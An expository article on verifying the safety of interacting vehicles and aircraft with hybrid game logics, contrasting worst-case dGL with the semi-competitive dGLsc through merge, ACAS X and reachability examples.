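# Verifying the safety of autonomous agents that share a safety goal but have different aims: nonzero-sum hybrid game logic

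## Hybrid games and what a safety proof about two agents says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets its specification. For ordinary software, the specification concerns the values that a program computes. For cars, trains and aircraft, which engineers call cyber-physical systems, it also concerns motion, because a program sets the brakes but physics determines where the vehicle ends up. When two such systems interact and nobody controls both, a proof about one must include some assumption about how the other behaves, because a move that is safe beside a cautious driver may cause a crash beside a reckless one.

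Hybrid game logics are formal languages for stating and proving what an agent can guarantee in a hybrid game. André Platzer's differential game logic (dGL) treats the two agents as opponents. *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic* (Butte and Platzer, 2025) introduces a successor, dGLsc, in which each agent has its own goal and the goals may overlap. Goals often overlap in traffic. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash and may disagree only about who goes first.

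### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system mixes discrete decisions with continuous motion. A car is the usual example. Its position and speed change smoothly, following a differential equation, while its acceleration jumps whenever the controller switches from throttle to brake. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, plots a possible crash between two such cars, in which the follower keeps accelerating, brakes late, and runs into the leader. By the time the follower brakes, its earlier decision to keep accelerating has left it no control choice within its physical limits that can prevent the crash.

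Whether a decision is safe therefore depends on the states that can follow it. A car heading towards a fixed point at speed v and slowing at a constant rate c needs v²/(2c) metres to stop, so it can stop in time exactly when v² ≤ 2c·d, where d is the distance left. At 10 m/s and 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 m. A car whose controller acts only once a second needs more room, since it may travel another 10 m before it can brake. Platzer remarks that systems are rarely safe without some bound on reaction time.

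A single crash in a faithful simulation shows that a design is unsafe. Passing tests cannot prove it safe, because speeds and distances are real numbers and no finite set of tests can cover the infinitely many possible situations.

### The operators of a hybrid game

*Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) distinguishes hybrid systems from hybrid games by who is in control. Agents with the same goals, under joint control, form a hybrid system. Agents with different goals and separate controllers form a hybrid game, in which different players make the choices, including how long a motion lasts. The players in a two-player game are conventionally called Angel and Demon, but the names don't imply good or bad intent.

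*Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) defines hybrid games as small programs built from seven operators. In the table, α and β stand for any games, and Q for any condition on the variables.

| Written | Name | Plain reading | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | assignment | x takes the value of e at once; nobody has a choice | set the acceleration to −5 |
| `{x′ = f(x) & Q}` | differential equation with evolution domain Q | x changes continuously; Angel picks the duration, and Q must hold throughout | the car brakes, and Q keeps its speed from going below zero |
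| `?Q` | test | Angel loses at once if Q is false; otherwise nothing happens | permit acceleration only below 20 m/s |
| `α ∪ β` | choice | Angel plays α or β | accelerate or brake |
| `α; β` | sequence | play α, then β | decide, then drive |
| `α∗` | repetition | play α again and again; Angel decides before each round whether to stop | run the control loop once more |
| `αᵈ` | dual | play α with the two players' controls swapped | the other car's decision |

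The evolution domain can serve as a timer. If a clock t starts at 0 with t′ = 1 and the domain requires t ≤ 2, the motion can last at most two units of time. If the domain constraint Q is false at the start, Angel loses immediately, because even a motion of zero duration would violate it.

When a test fails in a hybrid system, that run drops out of consideration, but in a hybrid game, the player who had to pass the test loses. If the player passes, play continues.

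When a game is repeated, Angel may play any number of rounds, including none, but must eventually stop. Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Hybrid Systems & Games*, shows why this rule is needed with a game in which Demon sets x to 0 or 1 in every round and Angel wants to end with x = 0. If Angel could go on forever, Demon could keep choosing 1, Angel could keep asking for another round, and nobody would win. Because Angel has to stop, Demon wins by always choosing 1, unless x was 0 at the start and Angel plays no rounds.

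The dual is the only operator that passes control from one player to the other. Platzer compares it to turning a chessboard around in the middle of a game. Inside `αᵈ`, Demon takes over every decision that Angel had in α: which branch to play, how long to drive, and when to stop repeating. Demon also takes over the risk of failing a test. The players' goals don't change, because the program contains only the rules of play and a separate formula states each player's goal. Demon's choice between two games is written `α ∩ β` for short, and an appendix to *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) gives the rule that `(α ∪ β)ᵈ` is the same game as `αᵈ ∩ βᵈ`. Demon's repetition is written `α×`.

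In engineering, Angel is usually the controller being designed and Demon is everything else. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) interpret the operators this way in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*. A choice by Demon can model another car accelerating or braking. A differential equation under Demon's control can model the delay before the controller can next act, and a repetition under Demon's control can model a control loop that must stay safe however long it runs.

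An example from Platzer combines most of the operators. Two robots, WALL·E and EVE, move along a line at equal speeds and at most 1 unit apart. WALL·E plays Demon, and EVE plays Angel and wants the gap to be no more than 1 when play ends.

`((u:=1 ∩ u:=−1); (g:=1 ∪ g:=−1); driveᵈ)×`

Here `drive` is short for a differential equation with a timer. Each robot's position changes at its current speed, its speed changes at the chosen acceleration, and the evolution domain limits how long this continues.

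In each round, WALL·E picks an acceleration u, EVE picks an acceleration g, and both robots then move for at most one unit of time. WALL·E decides how long each motion lasts within that limit and how many rounds there are. Neither robot actually controls time, but a designer working for EVE gives WALL·E this control in the model because nothing justifies assuming that the timing will favor EVE.

WALL·E picks u first, and EVE wins by setting g to the same value, so their speeds remain equal and the gap never changes. If EVE had to choose first, WALL·E could pick the opposite acceleration for one full unit of time, match EVE's acceleration in the next round, and stop with a gap of at least 2.

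EVE can copy WALL·E's move only because EVE sees it. Game theorists call this perfect information, which means that each player sees the full state and all earlier moves before it chooses. dGL, dGLsc and Butte's three-player logic all assume perfect information. They therefore exclude simultaneous moves, which, as Platzer points out, are equivalent to sequential moves where the second player cannot see the first player's move.

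### Two cars at a merge

A smaller game is enough to show how the assumptions about other agents differ. Two cars approach a merge from different lanes. Each is 40 m from the merge point, drives at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses the same braking figure for the safety controller's maximal braking.

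Car A decides after 2 s, with 20 m left. If it yields, it stops 10 m short of the merge. Car B decides after 3 s, with 10 m left, the last moment it can stop in time. If it yields, it stops exactly at the merge point. A car that goes keeps its speed and arrives after 4 s, so if both go, they crash.

Let A be Angel and B be Demon. Write a = 1 if A goes and a = 0 if it yields, and use b in the same way for B. The game is then:

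`(a:=0 ∪ a:=1); (b:=0 ∪ b:=1)ᵈ`

The assignment `a:=0` means that A yields, and `a:=1` means that A goes. The `∪` between them makes this a choice, which belongs to Angel (A) because no dual operator surrounds it. The semicolon means that the second bracket runs after the first. The second bracket sets `b` by the same kind of choice, but the dual operator, written as a raised `d`, gives that choice to Demon (B). Without the `d`, Angel would set both variables, and the program would describe two cars under one controller.

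The program contains no differential equations because speeds, distances, braking rates and decision times are all fixed, so each pair of choices produces exactly one motion. There is also no need to specify which player controls how long the motion lasts. A fuller model would let each car choose when to brake and how hard, but the game would be much longer.

Perfect information means that B knows a when it chooses b, which is physically plausible. After 3 s, car A has slowed to 5 m/s and is 12.5 m from the merge if it has yielded, or is 10 m away at full speed if it is going. An attentive car B could tell the difference, but real sensors can miss it. Platzer (2018), in *Hybrid Systems & Games*, observes that agents who share a goal may still act differently because they perceive the world differently. The game does not model such differences in perception.

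### Runs, strategies and winning regions

The merge game has four possible runs: both cars go and crash, A goes first, B goes first, or both stop and nobody gets through. Because only one of these runs ends in a crash, we need to define what it means for the encounter to be safe.

Platzer defines two operators in the logic of hybrid systems, one for "all reachable states satisfy the condition" and another for "at least one reachable state does". Under the first, the merge is unsafe, because one of the possible runs ends in a crash. Under the second it is safe, but only in the very weak sense that a crash can be avoided if both controllers happen to choose well. Additional choices always make a claim about every run harder to satisfy and a claim about some run easier, no matter who makes the choices. Platzer's slides for *Hybrid Systems & Games* show the limitation with a cart that two players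 push. A hybrid system can express that there are two choices of force, but not which player makes which choice.

A claim about strategies fills that gap. A strategy is a rule that selects an option every time its player has to move, and it is a winning strategy if it leads to the player's goal whatever the opponent does. At the merge, yielding is a winning strategy for A because it rules out a crash. The claim has the form "for some choice of a, for every choice of b, no crash", and it is true even though one of the four runs is a crash. Because the claim is about what A can do, it guarantees safety only if A follows the strategy. For two moves, the hybrid-systems logic can express the same claim by nesting its two operators, one for each move. But the nesting has a fixed depth, and a loop in which the players respond to each other round after round has no fixed number of moves.

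In the general case, the logics work with sets of states. A state assigns a real number to every variable. The variables here are a and b, and a fuller model would also include positions and speeds. A goal is a set of states in which a player wants the play to end. A player's winning region is the set of starting states from which it can reach its goal, given what the proof assumes about the other player. The goal has to be a set because a player can seldom force one particular end state. Platzer (2013) explains in *Lecture Notes on Winning Strategies & Regions* that the opponent could prevent this just by steering to a different state, even an equally good one.

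Even braking a single car involves a winning region, which for the goal "stop before the merge" is the set of speeds v and distances d with v² ≤ 2c·d. When B decides, its speed and distance are exactly on the boundary, v² = 2c·d.

For longer games the calculation runs backwards from the goal, one operator at a time. Write Win(α, X) for the states from which Angel wins game α with goal X. In dGL, four of the rules are:

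- Win(?Q, X) = the states in X where Q holds
- Win(α ∪ β, X) = Win(α, X) ∪ Win(β, X)
- Win(α; β, X) = Win(α, Win(β, X))
- Win(αᵈ, X) = the states outside Win(α, not X)

Let X be the set of states in which the two cars do not both go. B moves last, so the calculation begins with B's choice. By the rule for the dual, Angel is safe at that point exactly when the player making B's choice cannot force a crash, which is when a = 0. A moves before B and can reach such a state from any state by choosing `a:=0`. The winning region for "no crash" is therefore the set of all states.

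The rule for the dual contains the assumption about the other agent. In the form above, Demon leaves X whenever it can. This is right for a zero-sum game, where exactly one player wins and Demon's goal is everything outside Angel's goal. In a nonzero-sum game, each player has a separate goal, and both may win or both may lose. Their winning regions can overlap or leave some states in neither region.

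Suppose A wants to go first without a crash, and B only wants no crash. Both reach their goals if A goes and B yields, and both fail if they both go. In the zero-sum version, B's goal would be "A does not get through first", so a collision would count as a win for B. Butte and Platzer make the same objection using two aircraft on a collision course, where the intruder is not trying to cause the collision that the pilot is trying to avoid. The choice of goals matters as much as the choice of logic, though, because no run satisfies both players if B's goal is also to go first.

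### What the positions disagree about

If A yields, we can rule out a crash without assuming anything about B. If A goes, then one second later B is 10 m from the merge and can still brake in time, so whether they crash depends on whether B brakes. dGL treats B as an opponent that may not brake, so it cannot prove that A is safe if it goes. dGLsc lets A count on B's help when both can win. Other approaches assume that B plays its part in an equilibrium or obeys known traffic rules.

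Butte and Platzer warn that unsafe situations can still arise if every player assumes that the other will act to avoid the danger. If the two cars had decided at the same instant, each relying on the other to brake, both would have gone. Assuming the worst also causes problems, because a car that treats every other car as an opponent gives way at every merge, and two such cars may both stop. Both problems matter when choosing what a proof about A may assume about B.

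## Assuming the other agent is an opponent

dGL treats car B as an opponent, but nobody who uses the logic needs to believe that other drivers want to crash. The case for the assumption rests on how little A's designer can know about B.

Suppose A has a strategy that avoids a crash whatever B does. It works whether B is friendly, distracted, badly programmed or obedient to traffic rules, because in every case B chooses from the same physically possible moves. A's designer doesn't need to know B's goals, and the proof still holds after B's manufacturer changes the software. A proof that assumes more about B guarantees A's safety only if the assumption is true, and A's designer may have no way to check it.

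Platzer distinguishes true competition, such as a football match between robots, from "analytic competition", in which an analyst assumes opposition only to cover the worst case. Two robots that do not know each other's objectives compete in the analytic sense. If WALL·E knows neither EVE's program nor EVE's goal, the only safe assumption is that EVE might do anything it is physically able to do.

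Agents that share a safety goal can still endanger each other. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) points out that all pilots want to avoid collisions, but two pilots may choose conflicting ways to do so. Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in 2002 even though their onboard collision avoidance systems had given them instructions.

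### Two modalities and one winner

dGL has two operators, called modalities, for describing a game α. `⟨α⟩P` means that Angel has a strategy for ending α in a state where P holds, whatever Demon does. `[α]P` means that Demon has such a strategy, whatever Angel does. Each player controls the same choices in α in both formulas, which differ only in whose strategy they describe.

In the game `merge` between the two cars, A is Angel and B is Demon. Either car can prevent the crash alone. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", `⟨merge⟩¬(a=1 ∧ b=1)` is true because A can yield, and `[merge]¬(a=1 ∧ b=1)` is true because B moves second and can yield.

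Platzer's determinacy theorem is about players with opposite goals:

`¬⟨α⟩¬P ↔ [α]P`

Demon can force P if and only if Angel cannot force "not P". So when the goals are exact opposites, exactly one player has a winning strategy from each state. This is a stronger claim than saying that every play has exactly one winner. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same moment. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Every play has a winner, but neither player has a winning strategy. This cannot happen in dGL because the players take turns and see each other's moves.

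Platzer proves the theorem by showing, for each of the seven operators, that the states from which Angel cannot force "not P" are exactly those from which Demon can force P. For loops, the result depends on the rule that Angel must eventually stop repeating.

When a safety claim fails because A has no winning strategy, determinacy guarantees that B has a strategy that defeats A, which a designer can study. But dGL sorts states into only two kinds, so a state from which A would succeed with a little help from B counts as lost, just like a state from which a crash is unavoidable.

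### Working backwards through a loop

A loop needs more than the two backward steps that solved the merge. Platzer defines Win(α\*, X), the states from which Angel wins by repeating α, as the smallest set that contains X and every state from which one round of α gets Angel back into the set.

The obvious way to compute this set is to start with X, add the states from which Angel can reach X in one round, and continue until nothing new appears. For hybrid games this may never finish, even when Angel wins every play in finitely many rounds. Platzer gives a game that shows why. Angel wants to end with 0 ≤ x < 1 and has two options in each round:

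- subtract 1 from x
- add 1 to x, after which Demon lets x grow along x′ = x² for as long as Demon likes

From x = −0.5, Angel adds 1 and reaches 0.5. Demon can then increase x to any larger number. If Demon chooses a million, Angel wins by subtracting 1 about a million times. Since Demon can always choose a larger number, no number of rounds fixed in advance is enough. The backward computation therefore reaches x = −0.5 only in a further step taken after infinitely many finite-numbered steps. Platzer shows that other games need far longer transfinite sequences of steps.

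A proof can avoid the iteration by using an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and remains true after each round if the player chooses well. The proof then has to examine only one round to show that the player stays safe in a loop that the opponent controls. Finding the invariant usually takes insight into the particular system.

Platzer also proves that dGL's proof rules are relatively complete, meaning that they can prove every true dGL formula if the prover may assume the truths of a background logic rich enough to describe the same winning regions. No set of rules could prove them all without those assumptions, because no algorithm can list all the truths about hybrid systems, let alone hybrid games. In practice, a proof attempt may fail because nobody has found the invariant or because the arithmetic is too hard, but never because dGL lacks a rule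 for some way in which the players interact.

### Aircraft that can manoeuvre

Cleaveland and colleagues applied dGL to ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US aviation authority developed as the successor to TCAS. ACAS X is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. When it detects a possible collision, it gives the pilot one of 16 advisories, such as "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more".

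Earlier proofs about ACAS X assumed that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues let it manoeuvre. Their theorems have the form `P → [α]Q`, where P describes the starting conditions and Q rules out a near collision. The protected pilot therefore plays Demon, and the intruder plays Angel.

In the model where the intruder can change its climb rate, each round has three moves. First, Angel, the pilot's opponent, picks any advisory in a "safe region", which is defined by a formula relating the advisory to the aircraft's distance, height and speed. Because Angel makes this choice, the theorem covers every advisory in the region. Next, the pilot picks a vertical acceleration. The intruder then picks its own acceleration and may change it any number of times before the pilot can respond. This rule reflects the fact that ACAS X tracks an intruder's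 position and velocity but not its acceleration.

Let a be the minimum acceleration that the advisory requires, usually a quarter of gravity, and let c be the intruder's maximum acceleration. A pilot told to climb wins by accelerating at a + c until the climb rate relative to the intruder reaches the target, and at c afterwards. Until the target is reached, the pilot's acceleration relative to the intruder is at least a, even if the intruder climbs as hard as it can.

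For example, suppose both aircraft start in level flight at the same altitude and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Against an intruder that does not manoeuvre, a pilot who accelerates at a quarter of gravity gains 100 feet of separation about 5.6 seconds after starting to respond. If the intruder can accelerate at an eighth of gravity, the pilot needs three eighths of gravity to guarantee the same separation.

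Cleaveland and colleagues built seven models in three classes and proved a theorem for each in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that supports dGL.

| Class | What the theorem covers | Intruder's freedom, one model each | Steps in the proof script | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite-time | an advisory that is safe to follow forever | none; vertical; horizontal | 163–242 | 18–35 s |
| bounded-time | an advisory that is safe for a limited time | none; vertical | 540–724 | 112–319 s |
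| safeable | an advisory that is safe for a limited time, after which a safe follow-up exists | none; vertical | 2,782–3,402 | 1,404–1,786 s |

The safeable models are the most realistic. If every advisory had to be safe forever, the system would have to issue strong advisories early and often, and pilots might learn to ignore them. The bounded-time theorems are only a step towards the safeable ones, because they don't prove that a safe advisory will still be available at the end of the bounded time.

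The theorems cover only one intruder, and no model allows it to manoeuvre vertically and horizontally at once. Horizontal manoeuvres appear only in the infinite-time class, where the intruder has a maximum closing speed and cannot turn around to chase the other aircraft. The theorems also apply to safe regions, not directly to the table from which ACAS X selects its advisories. That table has more than 29 million interpolation regions, too many to verify directly, so a separate check must establish whether a given advisory lies in the safe region.

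The most important limit is the bound c. The pilot's aircraft must be able to accelerate at a + c or more, and Cleaveland and colleagues accept that no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable intruder. So even a worst-case proof relies on assumptions about the other agent's physical limits. The guarantee may fail if c is set too low, while setting it too high forces the pilot to manoeuvre harder than necessary or makes a proof impossible.

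The bounded-time and safeable models with a manoeuvring intruder allow some cooperation because the pilot uses an estimate of the intruder's acceleration. The two aircraft could agree on this estimate or the pilot could announce it, but the proofs set it to the worst case, c.

### Computing the worst case numerically

In dGL, the players make their choices between periods of motion, and the differential equation determines everything about each period except how long it lasts. Two vehicles, however, can also steer continuously while they move. Symbolaris' *Differential Game Logic for Hybrid Games*, the project page for dGL, describes an extension of the logic that allows this. Control engineers more often compute the answer numerically, using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Butte and Platzer cite Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), who compute sets much like winning regions by solving partial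 differential equations.

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives a version in which time advances in steps:

`V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_w V(f(x, u, w)) }`

Here x is the joint state of both agents, u is the protected agent's control, w is the other agent's control, and f gives the next state. The function g measures the safety margin, for example the distance between two cars minus the smallest acceptable distance. V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both agents play optimally, the protected agent to maximize that margin and the other agent to minimize it. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the winning region for staying safe forever. The maximum corresponds to Angel's choice in dGL, and the minimum corresponds to Demon's. Because the minimum comes second, the other agent chooses w knowing u.

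The traditional method stores V on a grid, and Hu puts its practical limit at about seven dimensions. With 50 grid points per dimension, seven dimensions require about 780 billion points. Hu's example, a car meeting a pedestrian crossing the road, has 18 dimensions. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V, but this loses the guarantee.

In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao (2026) explain that such a network can err in either direction, so it may classify an unsafe state as safe. They train their network so that the remaining error is on the cautious side. *ConDR* (2026) takes a similar approach and tests it on simulated vehicles, in some cases against an adversary that always turns towards its target. Its networks had the lowest collision rates of the methods compared, sometimes zero, without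 overriding the vehicle's normal controller more often.

The method also works for several robots at once, though less reliably. In *Manifold-constrained Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learning for Decentralized Multi-Agent Motion Planning*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2025) simulated robot arms carrying upright cups past each other. Each arm planned its own motion and treated every other arm as an adversary. With two arms, 82% of trials succeeded and 2% ended in a collision, compared with 67% and 33% for the same planner without the reachability constraint. With five arms, 57 of 100 trials succeeded and 4 ended in a collision. In the other 39, no arms collided but at least one failed to reach its goal. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to entanglement and tighter safety constraints, and the longer paths to the adversarial assumption.

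Each arm in this experiment checked its safety against the others one pair at a time. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes why that can fail with three or more agents. A robot between two others may be able to avoid either one, but only by moving into the path of the other. A collision is then inevitable, even though each pair looks safe. Researchers call such states a "leaky corner". Finding them without redoing the analysis for all agents together remains an open problem.

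### The price at the merge

Car A's full goal is to go first without a crash, which is a = 1 and b = 0. B moves last and can always choose b = 1, so A cannot force this outcome from any state. The winning region is therefore empty, and `⟨merge⟩(a=1 ∧ b=0)` is false everywhere. Under dGL's assumption, A can guarantee safety only by yielding. Repeating the encounter does not help, because an opponent can answer every "go" with another "go".

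Because dGL games are determined, B must have a strategy that keeps A from getting through safely, which is to go regardless of what A does. If A has already gone, B can follow this strategy only by crashing its own car. The dGL result therefore depends on a threat that no B that cared about its own safety would carry out. dGL can express a less hostile B, and Butte and Platzer show how to encode one, but the encoding takes manual work that duplicates effort.

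Under the worst-case assumption, A can still go first if B is far enough away. Suppose B cannot exceed 10 m/s, and A is 20 m from the merge when it decides. A reaches the merge in 2 seconds and needs one more to clear it, so it can safely go if B is more than 30 m from the merge. In the example, B is only 20 m from it, so A has to yield. The assumption is a problem when the cars are close enough that one of them has to give way.

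*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) measures this drawback in a simulated ramp merge. It compares planners that repeatedly optimise the car's next few controls, each with a different model of the other driver. Each planner drove 600 runs, half against a driver who yields and half against one who does not, and none had a collision.

| Planner | Merged in front | Time to complete | Control effort | Went first at an intersection |
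|---|---|---|---|---|
| assumes the worst case | 1.0% | 5.85 s | 105.3 | 2.6% |
| predicts the other driver's reactions | 24.6% | 4.93 s | 16.2 | 23.9% |
| also tests whether the driver will yield | 43.0% | 4.65 s | 12.6 | 48.5% |

The last planner briefly accelerates to see how the other driver responds, and goes first if that driver gives way. Only half of the drivers in the merge would yield, so its 43% is close to the most it could achieve without forcing its way in. The worst-case planner missed nearly all of these chances to go first.

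The comparison probably overstates how much the assumption itself hurts performance. The worst-case planner looks for a fixed sequence of accelerations that works whatever the other car does, while a dGL strategy can respond to the other car's moves as they happen. Qi and colleagues also gave the more successful planners the same model of driver behaviour that generated the simulated drivers, an advantage that real cars lack. Their perfect safety record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with drivers who do not fit the model.

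The worst-case planner also computes faster, taking 0.047 seconds on average, against 1.148 seconds for the planner that tests the other driver. Qi and colleagues built a controller that switches between planners according to the situation. It used the worst-case planner for 56.3% of all steps and the most computationally demanding one for only 1.4%, and it still merged in front in 44.8% of runs. So most of the computation occurs in a few critical moments.

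Hu compared two learned safety filters, which override a car's normal controller when danger approaches. One guarded against any physically possible movement by a person crossing the road. The other tracked what kind of road user the person might be and where they might be heading, and guarded only against movements consistent with those possibilities. In 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause failures, the first filter kept the car safe in 77.7% of trials and let it finish its task in 37.6%. The second kept it safe in 94.3% and let it finish in 99.8%. An exact worst-case solution would have kept the car safe from every starting position where safety could be guaranteed, so the first filter's failures must come from errors in the learned approximation or from starting positions where safety could not be guaranteed.

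The second filter relies on guesses about the other agent, which an opponent can exploit. In Hu's simulation, the opponent learned to move ambiguously so that the car could not tell what kind of road user it was facing. In a larger test of 20,000 trials, the car's inference failed in 475, and 338 of those (71%) ended unsafely, compared with about 0.5% of the trials in which the inference held.

Optimistic predictions can be dangerous even when nobody is trying to deceive the car. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) simulated an on-ramp merge in which the car had to work out whether an approaching vehicle would yield. Three of the planners tested made overly optimistic predictions and crashed in 15% to 25% of their 20 runs.

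## Assuming the other agent helps when both can win

Two pilots on a collision course may want to fly in different directions, but neither wants to collide. Butte and Platzer note that an engineer could model both aircraft as a single hybrid system, but that this assumes central control, which becomes infeasible as the number of aircraft grows. dGL keeps the controls separate, but it makes the second pilot's goal the exact opposite of the first's. If the first pilot's goal is "no collision, and heading north", the second wins either by colliding or by pushing the first off course.

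dGLsc keeps the programs of dGL and gives each player a goal of its own. A player may then have several moves that all lead to its own goal, and only some of them may suit the other player. A proof needs to know which of these moves the player will make.

### Semi-competitive behaviour

Butte and Platzer call their answer semi-competitive behaviour. It has three parts:

- A player that can win only picks options that let it win. It never loses on purpose.
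- If several options let it win, it always picks one that lets the other player win too, provided there is one.
- If no option lets it win, it does not help the other player.

A player that can no longer win is not necessarily hostile, but the other player cannot rely on its help and must be ready for any move it could make, as in dGL.

Breaking ties in the other player's favour is an assumption, and game theorists have also studied the opposite one. *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (2014) defines a secure equilibrium as one in which each player first maximises its own payoff and then minimises the other's.

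Butte and Platzer chose their tie-break to get as much cooperation as possible, especially in games with several steps. In their example, two players pick candy for each other, and Demon wants strawberry. If Angel gives it lemon, Demon has lost and has no reason to give Angel the right candy. If Angel gives it strawberry, Demon has won whatever it does next, so it gives Angel the candy Angel wants. A player that cares only about its own goal can therefore still benefit from helping early.

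Payoffs are binary, meaning a player either reaches its goal or does not. Each player also knows the other's goal. Butte and Platzer acknowledge that rational synthesis, an earlier method by Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, makes very similar assumptions about the players. Rational synthesis constructs new systems, while dGLsc verifies existing ones.

### Formulas with two goals

The two modalities of dGL each mention one goal. In dGLsc they mention two, and Angel's goal always comes first:

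- `⟨α⟩(P, Q)` means that Angel has a strategy for winning α by reaching P, knowing that Demon's goal is Q.
- `[α](P, Q)` means that Demon has a strategy for winning α by reaching Q, knowing that Angel's goal is P.

"Has a strategy" is a weaker claim here than in dGL, because the strategy only has to work against a semi-competitive player with the stated goal and may fail against any other player. When Q is exactly "not P", no outcome satisfies both players' goals, and the formula means the same as in dGL.

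Butte and Platzer show the difference between dGL and dGLsc with a one-move game in which Demon sets x to 1 or 0. The dGL formula `⟨(x:=1 ∪ x:=0)ᵈ⟩ x=1` is false because Demon picks 0 to stop Angel. In the dGLsc formula `⟨(x:=1 ∪ x:=0)ᵈ⟩(x=1, true)`, Demon's goal is "true", which every state satisfies. Demon wins either way, so it helps Angel by picking 1, and the formula is true.

### Winning regions for both players

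In dGL, Demon's winning region was whatever Angel's left over, but the two regions can now overlap or leave gaps, so Butte and Platzer define them side by side. Let X be Angel's goal and Y Demon's, both as sets of states. Write Ang(α, X, Y) for the states from which Angel wins α, and Dem(α, X, Y) for the states from which Demon wins it. (The paper uses the Greek letters ς and δ.)

| Game | Angel wins from | Demon wins from |
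|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | states that are in X once x has the value of e | states that are in Y once x has the value of e |
| `?Q` | states in X where Q holds | states in Y, and all states where Q is false |
| `{x′ = f(x) & Q}` | states from which some possible duration ends in X | states from which every possible duration ends in Y, or some possible duration ends in X ∩ Y |
| `α ∪ β` | Ang(α, X, Y) ∪ Ang(β, X, Y) | (Dem(α, X, Y) ∩ Dem(β, X, Y)) ∪ (Dem(α, X, Y) ∩ Ang(α, X, Y)) ∪ (Dem(β, X, Y) ∩ Ang(β, X, Y)) |
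| `α; β` | Ang(α, Ang(β, X, Y), Dem(β, X, Y)) | Dem(α, Ang(β, X, Y), Dem(β, X, Y)) |
| `αᵈ` | Dem(α, Y, X) | Ang(α, Y, X) |

Assignments and tests involve no decisions, so they work as in dGL. Demon still wins whenever Angel fails a test, even if Demon cannot achieve its own goal. This can mislead a modeller who ends the program with a test that Angel passes only if there was no crash. A crash would then count as a win for Demon, even if Demon's stated goal was also to avoid one. Butte and Platzer show that tests can replace goals, but only if the program tests both players and the claim holds whichever of them goes first.

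When game α is followed by game β, each player uses α to reach a state from which it can win β. The players' winning regions for β therefore become their goals for α, so a later opportunity to cooperate affects an earlier move.

Y appears in Angel's entries for choice and continuous motion only through the games inside them, because Angel controls these moves and needs no help. As Butte and Platzer point out, the region shows only that Angel has a winning option, not which option Angel will take.

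Demon's entry for choice is longer because Demon has to predict Angel's decision. Demon wins if it can win both α and β, since the decision then makes no difference. Demon also wins if both players can win α, or if both can win β, because Angel will pick an option they can both win. The formula excludes states where Demon can win α but not β, and Angel cannot win α. In those states, Angel picks β if it can win β, and may pick β even if it can win neither, because it is not obliged to help Demon.

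Continuous motion works the same way, but Angel has infinitely many options, one for each duration. Demon wins if the motion ends in Y for every duration. Demon also wins if the motion ends in X ∩ Y for at least one duration, because Angel will stop it there.

### Swapping the goals

dGLsc's rule for the dual swaps the players' goals, whereas dGL's takes complements. Inside `αᵈ`, Angel keeps the controls but plays for Demon's goal, while Demon plays for Angel's. A win for "Angel" inside the dual is therefore a win for the real Demon, and vice versa. This gives the last row of the table.

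The merge shows what the swap does to a continuous motion. Suppose A has just decided to go. B is 20 m from the merge, drives at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop. Let d be B's distance from the merge, and let B choose how long to keep driving before it brakes:

`{d′ = −10 & d ≥ 0}ᵈ`

A wants B to start braking with at least 10 m left, so its goal is d ≥ 10. By the rule for the dual, A wins if every duration B could choose ends with d ≥ 10, or if some duration ends in a state that satisfies both goals. The first condition fails because B could drive on for 1.5 seconds and have only 5 m left. dGL has only the first condition, so the claim that A wins is false in dGL. If B's goal is also d ≥ 10, the second condition holds because B can start braking within the first second. If B were only 8 m away, every duration would end with d < 10, and the claim would be false in both logics.

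### Two ways to win a loop

Angel wins a repetition if it has already reached its goal, or if it can play one more round and win from there. As an equation, this would be:

`Ang(α*, X, Y) = X ∪ Ang(α, Ang(α*, X, Y), Dem(α*, X, Y))`

The difficulty is that Demon's region appears on the right-hand side, and Demon's own equation would contain Angel's. Butte and Platzer avoid this tangle by separating competition from cooperation. Angel's winning region is the union of two sets:

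- **competing:** the smallest Z such that X ∪ Ang(α, Z, not Z) ⊆ Z
- **cooperating:** the smallest Z such that (X ∩ Y) ∪ (Ang(α, Z, Z) ∩ Dem(α, Z, Z)) ⊆ Z

When the players compete, Angel tries to reach the set Z and Demon tries to leave it, as in dGL. When they cooperate, both try to reach Z, starting from the states that satisfy both goals. The intersection of Ang and Dem ensures that both players win each round. Without it, a round in which one player fails a test and the other wins by default could count as cooperation.

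Both definitions take the smallest set satisfying the condition because the largest is always the set of all states, which gives no information about the game. The paper's main text omits the final "⊆ Z" from the cooperative formula, but the appendix includes it, as do the slides for the conference talk, Butte and Platzer's *Semi-Competitive Differential Hybrid Games* (2025).

Demon's region contains the same cooperative set. Its competitive set is different because Angel could stop after any round, so Demon must be in its goal at the start and after every round. This competitive set is the largest Z such that Z ⊆ Y ∩ Dem(α, not Z, Z). The smallest such Z would be useless because it is always empty.

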